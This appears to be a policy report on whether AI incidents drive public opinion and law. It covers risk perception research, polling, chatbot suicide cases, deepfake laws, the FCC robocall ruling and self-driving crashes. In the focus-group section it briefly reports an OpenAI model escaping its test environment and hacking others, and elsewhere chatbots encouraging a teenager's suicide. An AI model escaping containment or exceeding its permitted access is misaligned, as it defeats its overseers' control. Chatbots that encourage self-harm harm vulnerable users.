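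The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings followed the expected number of deaths instead. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

Slovic also argued that people treat an accident as information about what may come next, and that this "signal value" can matter more than the death toll. A train wreck can kill many people and cause little stir beyond the victims' families, because everyone understands trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system, such as a reactor or a genetics laboratory, can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come.

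On this theory, loss of control should be the most alarming of the six kinds of AI incident, since it is frightening, new and hard to understand. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian should have less signal value, because people already live with road deaths. These are only guesses, because Slovic's data compare average ratings of whole technologies, and two incidents with the same technology can differ greatly.

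### Named victims

People also seem to care more about an identifiable victim than about a statistic. This is hard to test because any detail that identifies a victim, such as a name or an age, may itself attract sympathy. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by revealing nothing about the victim and varying only whether the victim had already been chosen.

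They first ran a laboratory game with 76 students, each of whom started with $10. Half then lost their money in a draw, and each of the others could give some of theirs to one of the losers. Some drew their recipient's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Those who already had a number gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for the rest, although they never learned anything else about the recipient.

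The second experiment took place at Pittsburgh's airport, shopping centres and other public places. The researchers paid 234 people $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter from a housing charity. Half the letters said that the charity had already chosen a family for its next house, and half said that it would choose one later. People gave an average of $2.93 when the family had been chosen and $2.33 when it had not, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

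Later replications have weakened the case. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, covers a 2007 follow-up by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic. Maier and colleagues repeated that study in 2024 and found no effect. Another well-known experiment on single victims also showed no effect when it was repeated with 2,003 Americans.

Even if named victims do not attract larger donations, they may still affect regulation. A named victim has relatives who can testify and lobby for years, as Samya Stumo's parents did after the second 737 MAX crash. Journalists can also write a story about one person more easily than about a percentage.

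### How alarm feeds on itself

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues argued that some risks experts consider minor cause great public concern because psychological, social and cultural processes can amplify the response to a hazard. These processes can also dampen it. The economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein described one such process in detail in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999).

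Kuran and Sunstein start from the fact that people often judge a danger to be likely if they can easily think of an example. In their account, when a few people express alarm about an incident, others who know little about it take that alarm as evidence and repeat it. The example becomes easier to recall, so still more people find the danger plausible. Meanwhile, some of those with doubts keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous or in the pay of the industry. Their silence makes the agreement look wider than it is, and politicians respond to what they hear. Kuran and Sunstein call campaigners who start this process deliberately "availability entrepreneurs".

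One of their main cases is Love Canal, where residents discovered in the late 1970s that they were living beside an old chemical dump. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the evidence of damage to health was weak, but that local campaigning and heavy news coverage made it almost impossible to express doubt, and the Superfund law followed. Others interpret the health evidence differently.

If they are right about the process, forecasting which AI incident will drive regulation is harder than Slovic's two dimensions suggest. A cascade magnifies small initial differences, such as whether a victim's parents are willing to appear on television or what else is in the news, so two nearly identical incidents could have very different effects. The theory is also much better for explaining a cascade afterwards than for predicting which incident will start one.

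### What people find persuasive about AI

A message test from October 2025 comes closest to comparing AI harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly selected messages and asked for the most and least compelling. This forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call everything important.

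Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. The messages about children also performed most consistently, while one unpopular message (about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality) lowered the mental health theme's overall result. With only three messages per theme, the exact ranking is weak evidence. The researchers favour public campaigns on AI risk, and they measured which messages people preferred, not whether anyone then signed a petition.

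Human extinction caused by a new technology should score as high on dread and unfamiliarity as anything could, yet it ranked as the least persuasive theme, which fits poorly with Slovic's theory. The most likely explanation is that many people did not believe it. An accident has signal value because it has already happened, whereas a message about extinction is a prediction.

Focus groups support that explanation. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which a consultancy played scripted arguments for AI safety rules to conservative and liberal men and women. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, the consultancy replaced the warnings with the story of the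 Hugging Face breach, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment that July and hacked others. Most participants had never heard of the breach. Many were horrified, and participants now found the catastrophic risks much more plausible.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores, participants were not randomly assigned to the two rounds, and other parts of the script changed as well. Participants in the first round had supported all six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The breach made the danger more believable, but it may have added little support for regulation because participants already favored it.

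Proper experiments on AI opinion have mostly varied other things.

- *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between possible designs for AI rules. Those who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, while political ideology made no difference.
- Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either good or bad news about AI's environmental effects. The good news lowered support for regulation.
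- *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used short stories about AI mishaps, some trivial and some serious. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours. In another, it gives a customer the wrong allergy information, with life-threatening results. The study was about whether human-like wording affects opinion, but its stories would suit a comparison of incidents.

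In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign people to read a news story about one of the six kinds of AI incident or about something unrelated to AI, with all stories matched in length and style. Within each kind, they would separately vary the number of deaths, whether the story named a victim, and whether a company was clearly at fault. This would separate the effect of the kind of incident from the effects of its usual features. They would then ask readers about specific bills, including their costs, and have them rank AI against other national problems. Better still, they could give readers a real chance to write to a legislator, and repeat the questions a month later.

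Such a study would have to be large. If 70 per cent of people support a bill, reliably detecting a rise to 75 per cent takes about 1,250 people per group, or nearly 9,000 for six kinds of incident and a comparison group. It would measure only how people react once they have read the story. An incident's total effect also depends on how many people hear of it, and relatively few heard of the Hugging Face breach.

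### Polls before and after real incidents

Polls are a cruder way to measure the effect of an incident, but they cover real incidents. The most useful polls repeat a question in the same words. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, repeated one about two months after the Hugging Face breach. It found that 53 per cent of American adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) put the figure at 55 per cent in March, up 11 points in a year. The 11-point increase therefore came before the breach, and the breach did not visibly add to it.

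During the period of that earlier increase, in August 2025, the lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT, became public. Little of the increase should be attributed to the lawsuit, because worry about jobs also grew, and no single incident explains that growth. Quinnipiac University (2026) reports a 14-point rise in the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with a 5-point rise in the share saying the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Gallup (2026) found a smaller rise on a similar question about jobs.

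| Question | Pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac University | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
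| AI will reduce US jobs over ten years | Gallup | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |

The flat result after the breach is weak evidence that the breach had no effect. In a poll of about 1,000 people, a change of less than roughly four points could be sampling error, and a question about daily life is a poor test of fears about rogue AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll on 18–21 September, suggests that concern did rise. When Quinnipiac asked directly, after a summer of news about AI agents doing harm on their own, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about agents doing harm on their own. Loss of control had therefore not become the public's main AI worry.

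Comparing results from different pollsters is misleading here. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast in a September poll, and Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, put the figure at 64 per cent in October. A reader who treated these figures as a trend would conclude that the breach had reassured people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the same core questions to about 1,300 adults in February–March and again in June–July, so another wave would allow a cleaner comparison.

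Search data add a little support for the idea that deaths get people's attention. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction warnings of 2023 and the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, then rose in late August 2025 with the news of AI-related suicides. People may search for a subject without wanting a law, but searches are at least actual behavior, and the timing of the rise fits an incident.

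### Narrative numbing

Events may now attract less attention than they used to. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* argues that polarisation and a flood of information and misinformation have made it harder to reach the public with any story about a disaster. The study compares Google searches over a year for 18 hurricanes, six before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after. Searches were significantly lower during and after the pandemic than before it.

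The decline may be real but have a cause other than numbing. Hurricanes vary in strength and in how many people they hit, and six per period is too few to average out those differences. People may also have moved from Google to other sources. Google Trends measures a term's share of all searches, so a hurricane's score can fall because people are searching more for other things. The late rise in searches about AI regulation suggests that the public is not numb to everything.

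People who hear about an event may also interpret it according to their party. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to investigate why AI had not become strongly polarising. Some party differences have since become clear in the United States. In September, YouGov found that 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that Democrats' confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent between late 2024 and August 2026, while Republicans' rose from 45 to 56 per cent. The overall figure stayed close to 46 per cent, so results that weren't broken down by party would not have shown the change.

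Views on policy have split much less. In the same survey, 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. This suggests AI is less like guns than it might appear, although the two parties could easily disagree on specific bills even if both want "strict regulation".

### From opinion to votes and laws

Americans supported AI regulation before any of the recent alarms. A survey published on 14 August 2025 by CISSM (2025), a research centre at the University of Maryland, found that majorities in both parties supported five proposals then before Congress, even after hearing the arguments against them. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 86 per cent favoured a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. After the breach, Quinnipiac found that the same percentage favoured independent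 safety standards, even if they slowed development. The questions differ, so the two polls don't measure change, but they do show that support was already too high for an incident to increase it much.

A voter can favour an off switch for AI and never think about it when choosing a candidate. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues' organisation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Their later focus groups found that even people who worried about losing their jobs to AI rarely connected this with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. An incident could therefore matter more by making AI a higher priority for voters than by winning over the few opponents of regulation, and polls that measure only support would miss this effect.

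The way campaigners present an incident may also affect what people expect from the government. *The Effects of Policy Success Versus Failure Narratives* describes an experiment with short news videos about policies that had succeeded or failed. Both kinds of video made the issue seem more important, but those about failures also made viewers more cynical about the government's ability to deal with it. Some liberals in the Engagious groups had similar doubts and expected companies to flout any new rules.

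Legislators can reject a measure even when the public overwhelmingly supports it. In early 2013, after the Sandy Hook shooting, around nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. A bill to extend the checks got 54 votes in the Senate that April, six short of the 60 it needed.

Legislators can also act when public opinion has barely changed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills on frontier models before Congress in early December 2026, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. They write that politicians had turned vague statements into bill text within the past few months. Only one of the three had sponsors from both parties, and Congress had passed none of them. Over roughly the same months, Quinnipiac's main measure of public concern hardly changed. Members of Congress may have been reacting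 to the incidents themselves, to experts and campaigners, or to what they thought voters would soon want.

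## AI harms to identifiable people and the laws that followed

Before Congress had any serious bills on frontier models, other AI harms had led to laws. Most had victims whom the public knew by name or story and whose relatives could testify to legislators. These harms include the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, fake nude pictures of schoolgirls, a robocall in a president's cloned voice, two accidents with self-driving cars, and the Dutch tax office's false accusations of fraud. The chatbot deaths and the fake nudes changed the law most clearly, while the car accidents had little effect on it, although one killed a pedestrian.

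### Sewell Setzer and California's first chatbot law

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. The public learned of the conversations only in October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Newspapers printed some of the messages, in which Setzer told the bot about suicidal thoughts and it answered in character as a queen from *Game of Thrones*, saying she would die if she lost him.

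A Belgian man had died after similar conversations in 2023, but his case led to no comparable law. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports another such death, that of Juliana, a girl from Thornton, Colorado, who had started using chatbots at 13. She died three months before Setzer, but her family did not sue until September 2025. In Birkland's terms, the focusing event was the Setzer lawsuit rather than the first death, because the public and officials learned of the harm from it at the same time.

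Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, on 30 January 2025, according to the technology law tracker Digital Policy Alert. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing that April, *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), reprints part of Setzer's last conversation and quotes Padilla as saying that his death made it "evident just how dangerous this technology can be for children". Garcia testified for the bill at several hearings.

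The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has these main requirements for companies that offer companion chatbots:

- They must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled.
- They must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line.
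- If they know that a user is a minor, they must show a reminder to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.
- From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

SB 243 was well advanced when a second case became public. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Rancho Santa Margarita, California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They alleged that ChatGPT, which their son had first used for homework, had coached him on suicide and encouraged him to keep his thoughts from his family. Padilla wrote to colleagues the next day, arguing that the case made it necessary for the bill to keep covering general-purpose products like ChatGPT (California State Senate, 2025). The final definition includes any chatbot that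 can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, apart from listed exceptions such as customer service bots. The legislature passed the bill on 11 September, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October.

The bill lost some provisions despite the two deaths. The April version would also have banned rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique familiar from gambling and social media, and required regular outside audits. Late amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters as a result, according to a later California Legislature analysis. The ban on unpredictable rewards was also dropped, but the suicide protocol, which matched the incidents most closely, remained. Thalidomide similarly helped preserve only some provisions of the 1962 drug bill.

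SB 243 does well on the tests of whether an event drove a law, because its sponsor cited Setzer throughout and the bill became law within a year of the lawsuit. It is less clear whether California would have passed something similar anyway. The state had already restricted addictive social media feeds, and the April analysis quotes an essay on "addictive intelligence" that appeared two months before the lawsuit. A rule about addictive chatbots was therefore plausible without Setzer, but a duty specifically about suicide was much less likely, at least so soon. New York adopted a similar duty in May 2025, before the Raine lawsuit, so such laws did not depend on Raine's case.

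### Adam's Law

On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), AB 1064 would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom promised to work on a replacement. Early in 2026, OpenAI, which the Raines were suing, proposed a ballot measure with Common Sense Media, the children's group behind the vetoed bill. They dropped the measure after other campaigners objected, but legislators used its framework for their next bill, which became the law named after the Raines' son.

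The bill, SB 1119, passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. In a California State Senate press release, *A Victory for Children*, Raine's parents called it "a serious and much needed step forward". *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI also supported it. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and the statute's official name is "Adam's Law". OpenAI's position was similar to that of the drug makers who expected a law in the 1930s.

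Several rules in the statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, closely match details of the two cases, though the statute does not give a reason for each rule.

| What the families alleged or OpenAI acknowledged | Rule in Adam's Law |
|---|---|
| Setzer's chatbot had a romantic relationship with him and professed feelings | Reasonable measures to stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest in a child or claiming emotions |
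| OpenAI said its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations | By default, one hour per session, two hours a day, and no memory of earlier conversations |
| ChatGPT encouraged Raine to keep his thoughts from his family | Reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging a child from telling an adult; if suicide seems imminent, an alert to a linked parent or a direct route to a crisis line |
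| Raine's parents found the conversations only after his death | Companies must keep records that show serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years |

Companies must either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child, whereas most states' chatbot laws protect minors only when the company knows or has reason to know their age. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the methods for checking age come from two earlier California statutes, one on app stores and operating systems and the other on social media. Most of the new duties start in July 2027.

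The bill also became weaker before it passed. Under the version the Assembly committee examined on 1 July, a linked parent would have received an alert within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any covered harm, and the state's attorney general would have received every audit report. The enacted law limits alerts to credible and imminent threats of suicide or self-harm, and the attorney general can obtain an audit report only for cause. It still restored the independent audits that had been dropped from SB 243 a year earlier. California would probably have passed some sequel to SB 243 without the Raine case, since Newsom had promised one, but he made that promise seven weeks after the Raine lawsuit.

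Some people doubt that these laws will help. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety, warns of moral panic, and argues that many of the bills copy measures that were ineffective for social media, such as age verification. Ambrose's employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, generally opposes strict technology regulation, but the criticism resembles Romano's criticism of financial laws passed in response to crises.

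### Other chatbot laws

Laws on companion chatbots spread quickly, and twelve states had passed one by September 2026. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws differ much more in their other requirements. Connecticut's, for example, forbids offering minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. Legislators' consistent inclusion of a suicide protocol suggests that they were responding to the deaths, though they may also have copied one another's bills.

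New York went further than its 2025 law on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a bill that bans a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18, including flattery, sexual material and suggestions that the chatbot is a real person. Penalties can include shutting down the chatbot, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Companies had about two months to comply. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that they must offer more than one way to check a user's age, including one that doesn't require government ID. Eight states had also sued OpenAI that month under existing consumer protection laws.

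In Washington, the same deaths led to hearings, an inquiry and bills. Raine's father and Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and the Federal Trade Commission questioned seven companies about their chatbots. The House passed a package of online safety measures for children on 29 June 2026, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes unresolved differences with the Senate's versions. A Senate committee advanced four proposals, some about chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". According to ABC News, Congress was still doing little to regulate AI at the end of October.

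Child safety nonetheless gets unusual protection in Washington. President Trump's December 2025 executive order to discourage state AI laws called for a national framework that would override many of them but exempt those on child safety.

Foreign governments have written similar rules. In September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator registered industry codes that require companion chatbots to check users' ages before producing sexual or self-harm content. That December, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would require a human to take over when a user talks about suicide. Neither country acted in response to a death of its own, so a well-publicised case may affect policy in other countries. However, both governments already regulated online content heavily and may have acted for their own reasons.

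### Fake nude pictures and the Take It Down Act

In October 2023, students at high schools in Aledo, Texas, and Westfield, New Jersey, used AI tools to make fake nude pictures of girls in their classes. Two of the girls, Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, campaigned with their parents. Berry's family had spent months trying to get the pictures removed from Snapchat and succeeded only after the office of Senator Ted Cruz of Texas contacted the company.

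Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the session ended before the House voted. The next Congress took it up with the backing of First Lady Melania Trump, and the House approved it by 409 votes to 2. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the bill cleared Congress on 28 April 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

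The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers any "digital forgery", a fake that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Platforms had a year to set up a process for removal requests. They must now take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rules.

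The 48-hour deadline addresses the Berry family's complaint, but much of the rest of the Act comes from older proposals. Members of Congress had been trying since at least 2016 to make "revenge porn" a federal crime, and nearly every state already had a law against it. The Act covers authentic pictures as well as fakes, so the deepfake cases also helped to pass a proposal that had nothing to do with AI. Because the cases broke a deadlock in Congress, they pass the test of whether a similar law was coming anyway. The First Lady's support makes that conclusion less certain, because the same bill had failed a few months before she took it up.

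The case of a more famous victim, the singer Taylor Swift, did not lead to a law as quickly. In January 2024, fake sexual images of her received tens of millions of views on X. Within a week, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of such fakes sue the people responsible. The Senate passed it in July, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended. The outcomes may have differed because Congress finds it easier to protect children than celebrities, although the two bills also had different content.

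The main criticism of the Take It Down Act is that its removal process is easy to abuse. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that nonconsensual intimate images are a serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". A platform has two days to judge a removal request and is not liable for removing lawful material in good faith, so it has good reason to delete anything doubtful.

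South Korea had acted earlier. In August 2024 journalists and campaigners exposed large Telegram groups in which users, many of them teenagers, shared fake sexual images of classmates, teachers and relatives. On 26 September the National Assembly made it a crime to possess or watch such images, punishable by up to three years in prison. The Assembly could move this exceptionally quickly partly because South Korea had banned making sexual deepfakes for distribution in 2020, after an earlier Telegram scandal, so it only had to extend the offence.

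### The Grok images

In the last days of 2025, users of X discovered that Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, would edit photographs of real women and children to show them in underwear or sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers, then announced in mid-January that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way.

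In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026. The government also announced that it would bring into force an offence of creating intimate images without consent, which Parliament had passed in June 2025. The offence took effect on 6 February. Ministers had already promised a ban on "nudification" tools in December, shortly before the Grok scandal. The scandal therefore sped up British policy much more than it changed its direction.

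The scandal had a larger effect on European Union law. The European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January under existing rules for large platforms. EU institutions were also negotiating changes to the AI Act at the time, mainly to delay and simplify it. In May, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to include a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The Commission's original proposal, published a few weeks before the scandal, had contained no such ban. Like the free credit freezes after the Equifax breach, the ban was part of a package that mostly loosened the rules.

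The EU ban applies to the AI system itself, while the Take It Down Act applies to those who publish the system's output. The EU ban still covers only one use, and a developer can comply by blocking that use.

### The fake Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call from a voice that sounded like President Biden's, telling them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the call and later claimed he did it to draw attention to the danger and prompt regulation.

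Twelve days later, on 2 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a ruling confirming that the limits on "artificial" voices in a 1991 telephone marketing law apply to AI-generated voices. Callers therefore need the recipient's prior consent to use such voices, except in emergencies and a few other cases.

Most of this apparently fast response was already under way before the New Hampshire robocall. The ruling, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), explains that the agency opened an inquiry on 16 November 2023 and suggested then that the law covered cloned voices. On 16 January 2024, five days before the robocall, 26 state attorneys general urged the agency to confirm this. No commenter opposed the conclusion. The ruling cites the robocall only in a footnote, although Commissioner Geoffrey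 Starks discussed it at greater length in a separate statement.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) attributes the proposal to both the robocall and the attorneys general. ASIS International's *FCC Bans Robocalls Using AI-Generated Voices* reports that the agency's efforts "ramped up" after the call. Both are compatible with the most likely account, in which the FCC would have made the same decision without the robocall, but weeks or months later. The case therefore easily meets the test of timing but mostly fails the requirement that no similar rule was already about to pass.

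The ruling was also a weak remedy for election deception, because it clarified an old consent requirement and did not address deceptive political messages as such. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for faking the caller's telephone number, which was already illegal. Later in 2024, the agency issued a notice that went well beyond the February ruling, proposing to define AI-generated calls and require callers to disclose them.

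### Uber and Cruise

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. Federal investigators found that the software had not been designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings, and that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days later. Uber also stopped its tests elsewhere, and it sold its self-driving division in 2020.

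No federal statute followed. The main bill before Congress at the time would have made self-driving cars easier to deploy and limited the states' power to regulate them. The House had passed one version in 2017, but the Senate's version failed at the end of 2018. Several senators had objected to it before the crash, and Herzberg's death gave them another argument. An incident can affect the law by stopping a bill, and that effect would not show up in a count of new statutes.

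On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It accused the company of misrepresenting the vehicle's safety and of not initially showing officials the footage of the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

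Statutes changed very little. California passed a law in 2024 that lets police report traffic violations by driverless cars to the department, but legislators also had other reasons for passing it, including cars that had blocked fire engines. Much of the difference from the chatbot cases is due to permits, which allowed Arizona and California to remove both companies' cars from the road within weeks and left legislators with less to do. No agency had a comparable power over companion chatbots in 2024. The Three Mile Island and Therac-25 accidents followed the same pattern as the driverless car cases.

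### The Dutch benefits scandal

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It often demanded back everything they had received, which bankrupted some families. The authority used a self-learning model to choose which claims to check, and one of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The government resigned over the scandal on 15 January 2021.

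The case does not fit the idea of a focusing event well, because the harm built up over years and officials knew of it long before the public did. The model was also a secondary cause. It affected who came under suspicion, but a harsh law and the officials who applied it turned small errors into ruinous debts. Dutch politicians responded with compensation for the parents, a public register of government algorithms and a new unit at the data protection authority to oversee algorithms.

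The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, three months after the resignation. The timing is mostly a coincidence, since the Commission had set out its plans in a white paper in February 2020. The proposal already classed AI that decides on public benefits as "high-risk". But members of the European Parliament and campaigners repeatedly cited the scandal during the negotiations, especially when arguing for a duty to assess the effect on people's rights before using such systems. The final Act of 2024 imposes that duty on public bodies, among others. The scandal probably helped to add or strengthen the duty, but it did not drive the Act as a whole.

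### Whether the first focusing event has already happened

The incidents differ widely in how much they contributed to the rules that followed.

| Incident | Main rule | Time from publicity to rule | Was a similar rule coming anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setzer lawsuit, October 2024 | SB 243, California | 12 months | Perhaps, but probably without the suicide protocol |
| Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | Adam's Law, California | 12 months | Probably a weaker one |
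| School deepfakes in the US, October 2023 | Take It Down Act, United States | 19 months | Probably not so soon |
| Telegram deepfakes, August 2024 | Ban on possession, South Korea | About a month | Probably not so soon |
| Grok images, January 2026 | British offence in force; EU ban agreed | One month; four months | Yes in Britain, probably not in the EU |
| Biden robocall, January 2024 | FCC ruling | 12 days | Yes |
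| Uber death, 2018 | No major statute | – | – |
| Cruise injury, 2023 | Minor state law | About a year | Probably |
| Dutch benefits scandal | Part of the EU AI Act | Over three years | Yes, for most of the Act |

Sexual deepfakes meet all three tests for a binding national statute, so they count as a harm that drove regulation even under the strict definition. The first focusing event in AI policy has therefore already happened. South Korea's law is the earliest in the table, and the Take It Down Act followed eight months later. If state laws count, the chatbot deaths also qualify.

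The text of the Take It Down Act is not specific to AI, since it applies equally to fakes made by hand and to real photographs. But AI made fakes easy enough for schoolchildren to produce, which changed the bill's prospects. One could also object that no single event was decisive, since thousands of people had suffered sexual deepfakes since 2017, and the cases in Aledo and Westfield stood out mainly because the families campaigned. This is consistent with Kingdon's account, in which an event rarely works alone.

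A more serious objection is that none of these rules controls the development of frontier models. The Take It Down Act punishes people who publish nonconsensual intimate images and requires platforms to remove them. The robocall ruling applies to callers. A company can comply with SB 243 by adding warnings and a crisis referral without changing the model. Someone who fears a cyberattack by an AI system, or a loss of control over one, could reasonably say that the event they fear has not happened.

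Adam's Law is a partial exception. It requires companies to assess risks before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, take measures to reduce those risks, and submit to independent audits. People also propose these tools for frontier models, and the law will probably cover some general-purpose chatbots built on such models. But the assessment is about harm to child users, and a company that excludes children can avoid nearly all of the law's requirements. The law also does not apply to models used only internally.

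The objection about frontier models is therefore right about what the laws cover, but incidents have already driven regulation of AI products that hurt individuals, where legislators could write a rule around the harm they had just heard described. It is unclear whether such laws make broader regulation more or less likely. California moved from a weak chatbot law to a much stronger one in 11 months, so one law can lead to another. But companies have also learned to shape these laws, and McQue reports that some are seeking wording that would exempt their most important products.

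## Alarms over powerful AI models and the official response, 2022 to 2026

Laws about chatbots and fake nudes barely regulate the development of frontier models. Those models caused separate alarms in 2026, and officials responded differently. The Trump administration issued an executive order, restricted two models for about two weeks, collected voluntary promises from six companies and set up a task force. Members of Congress wrote bills, but Congress enacted none. The statutes that bind frontier developers, in the European Union, California and New York, all predate the 2026 alarms, and no disaster prompted them.

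### ChatGPT and the EU AI Act

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The launch itself harmed nobody, but it showed millions of people, including legislators, what a language model could do.

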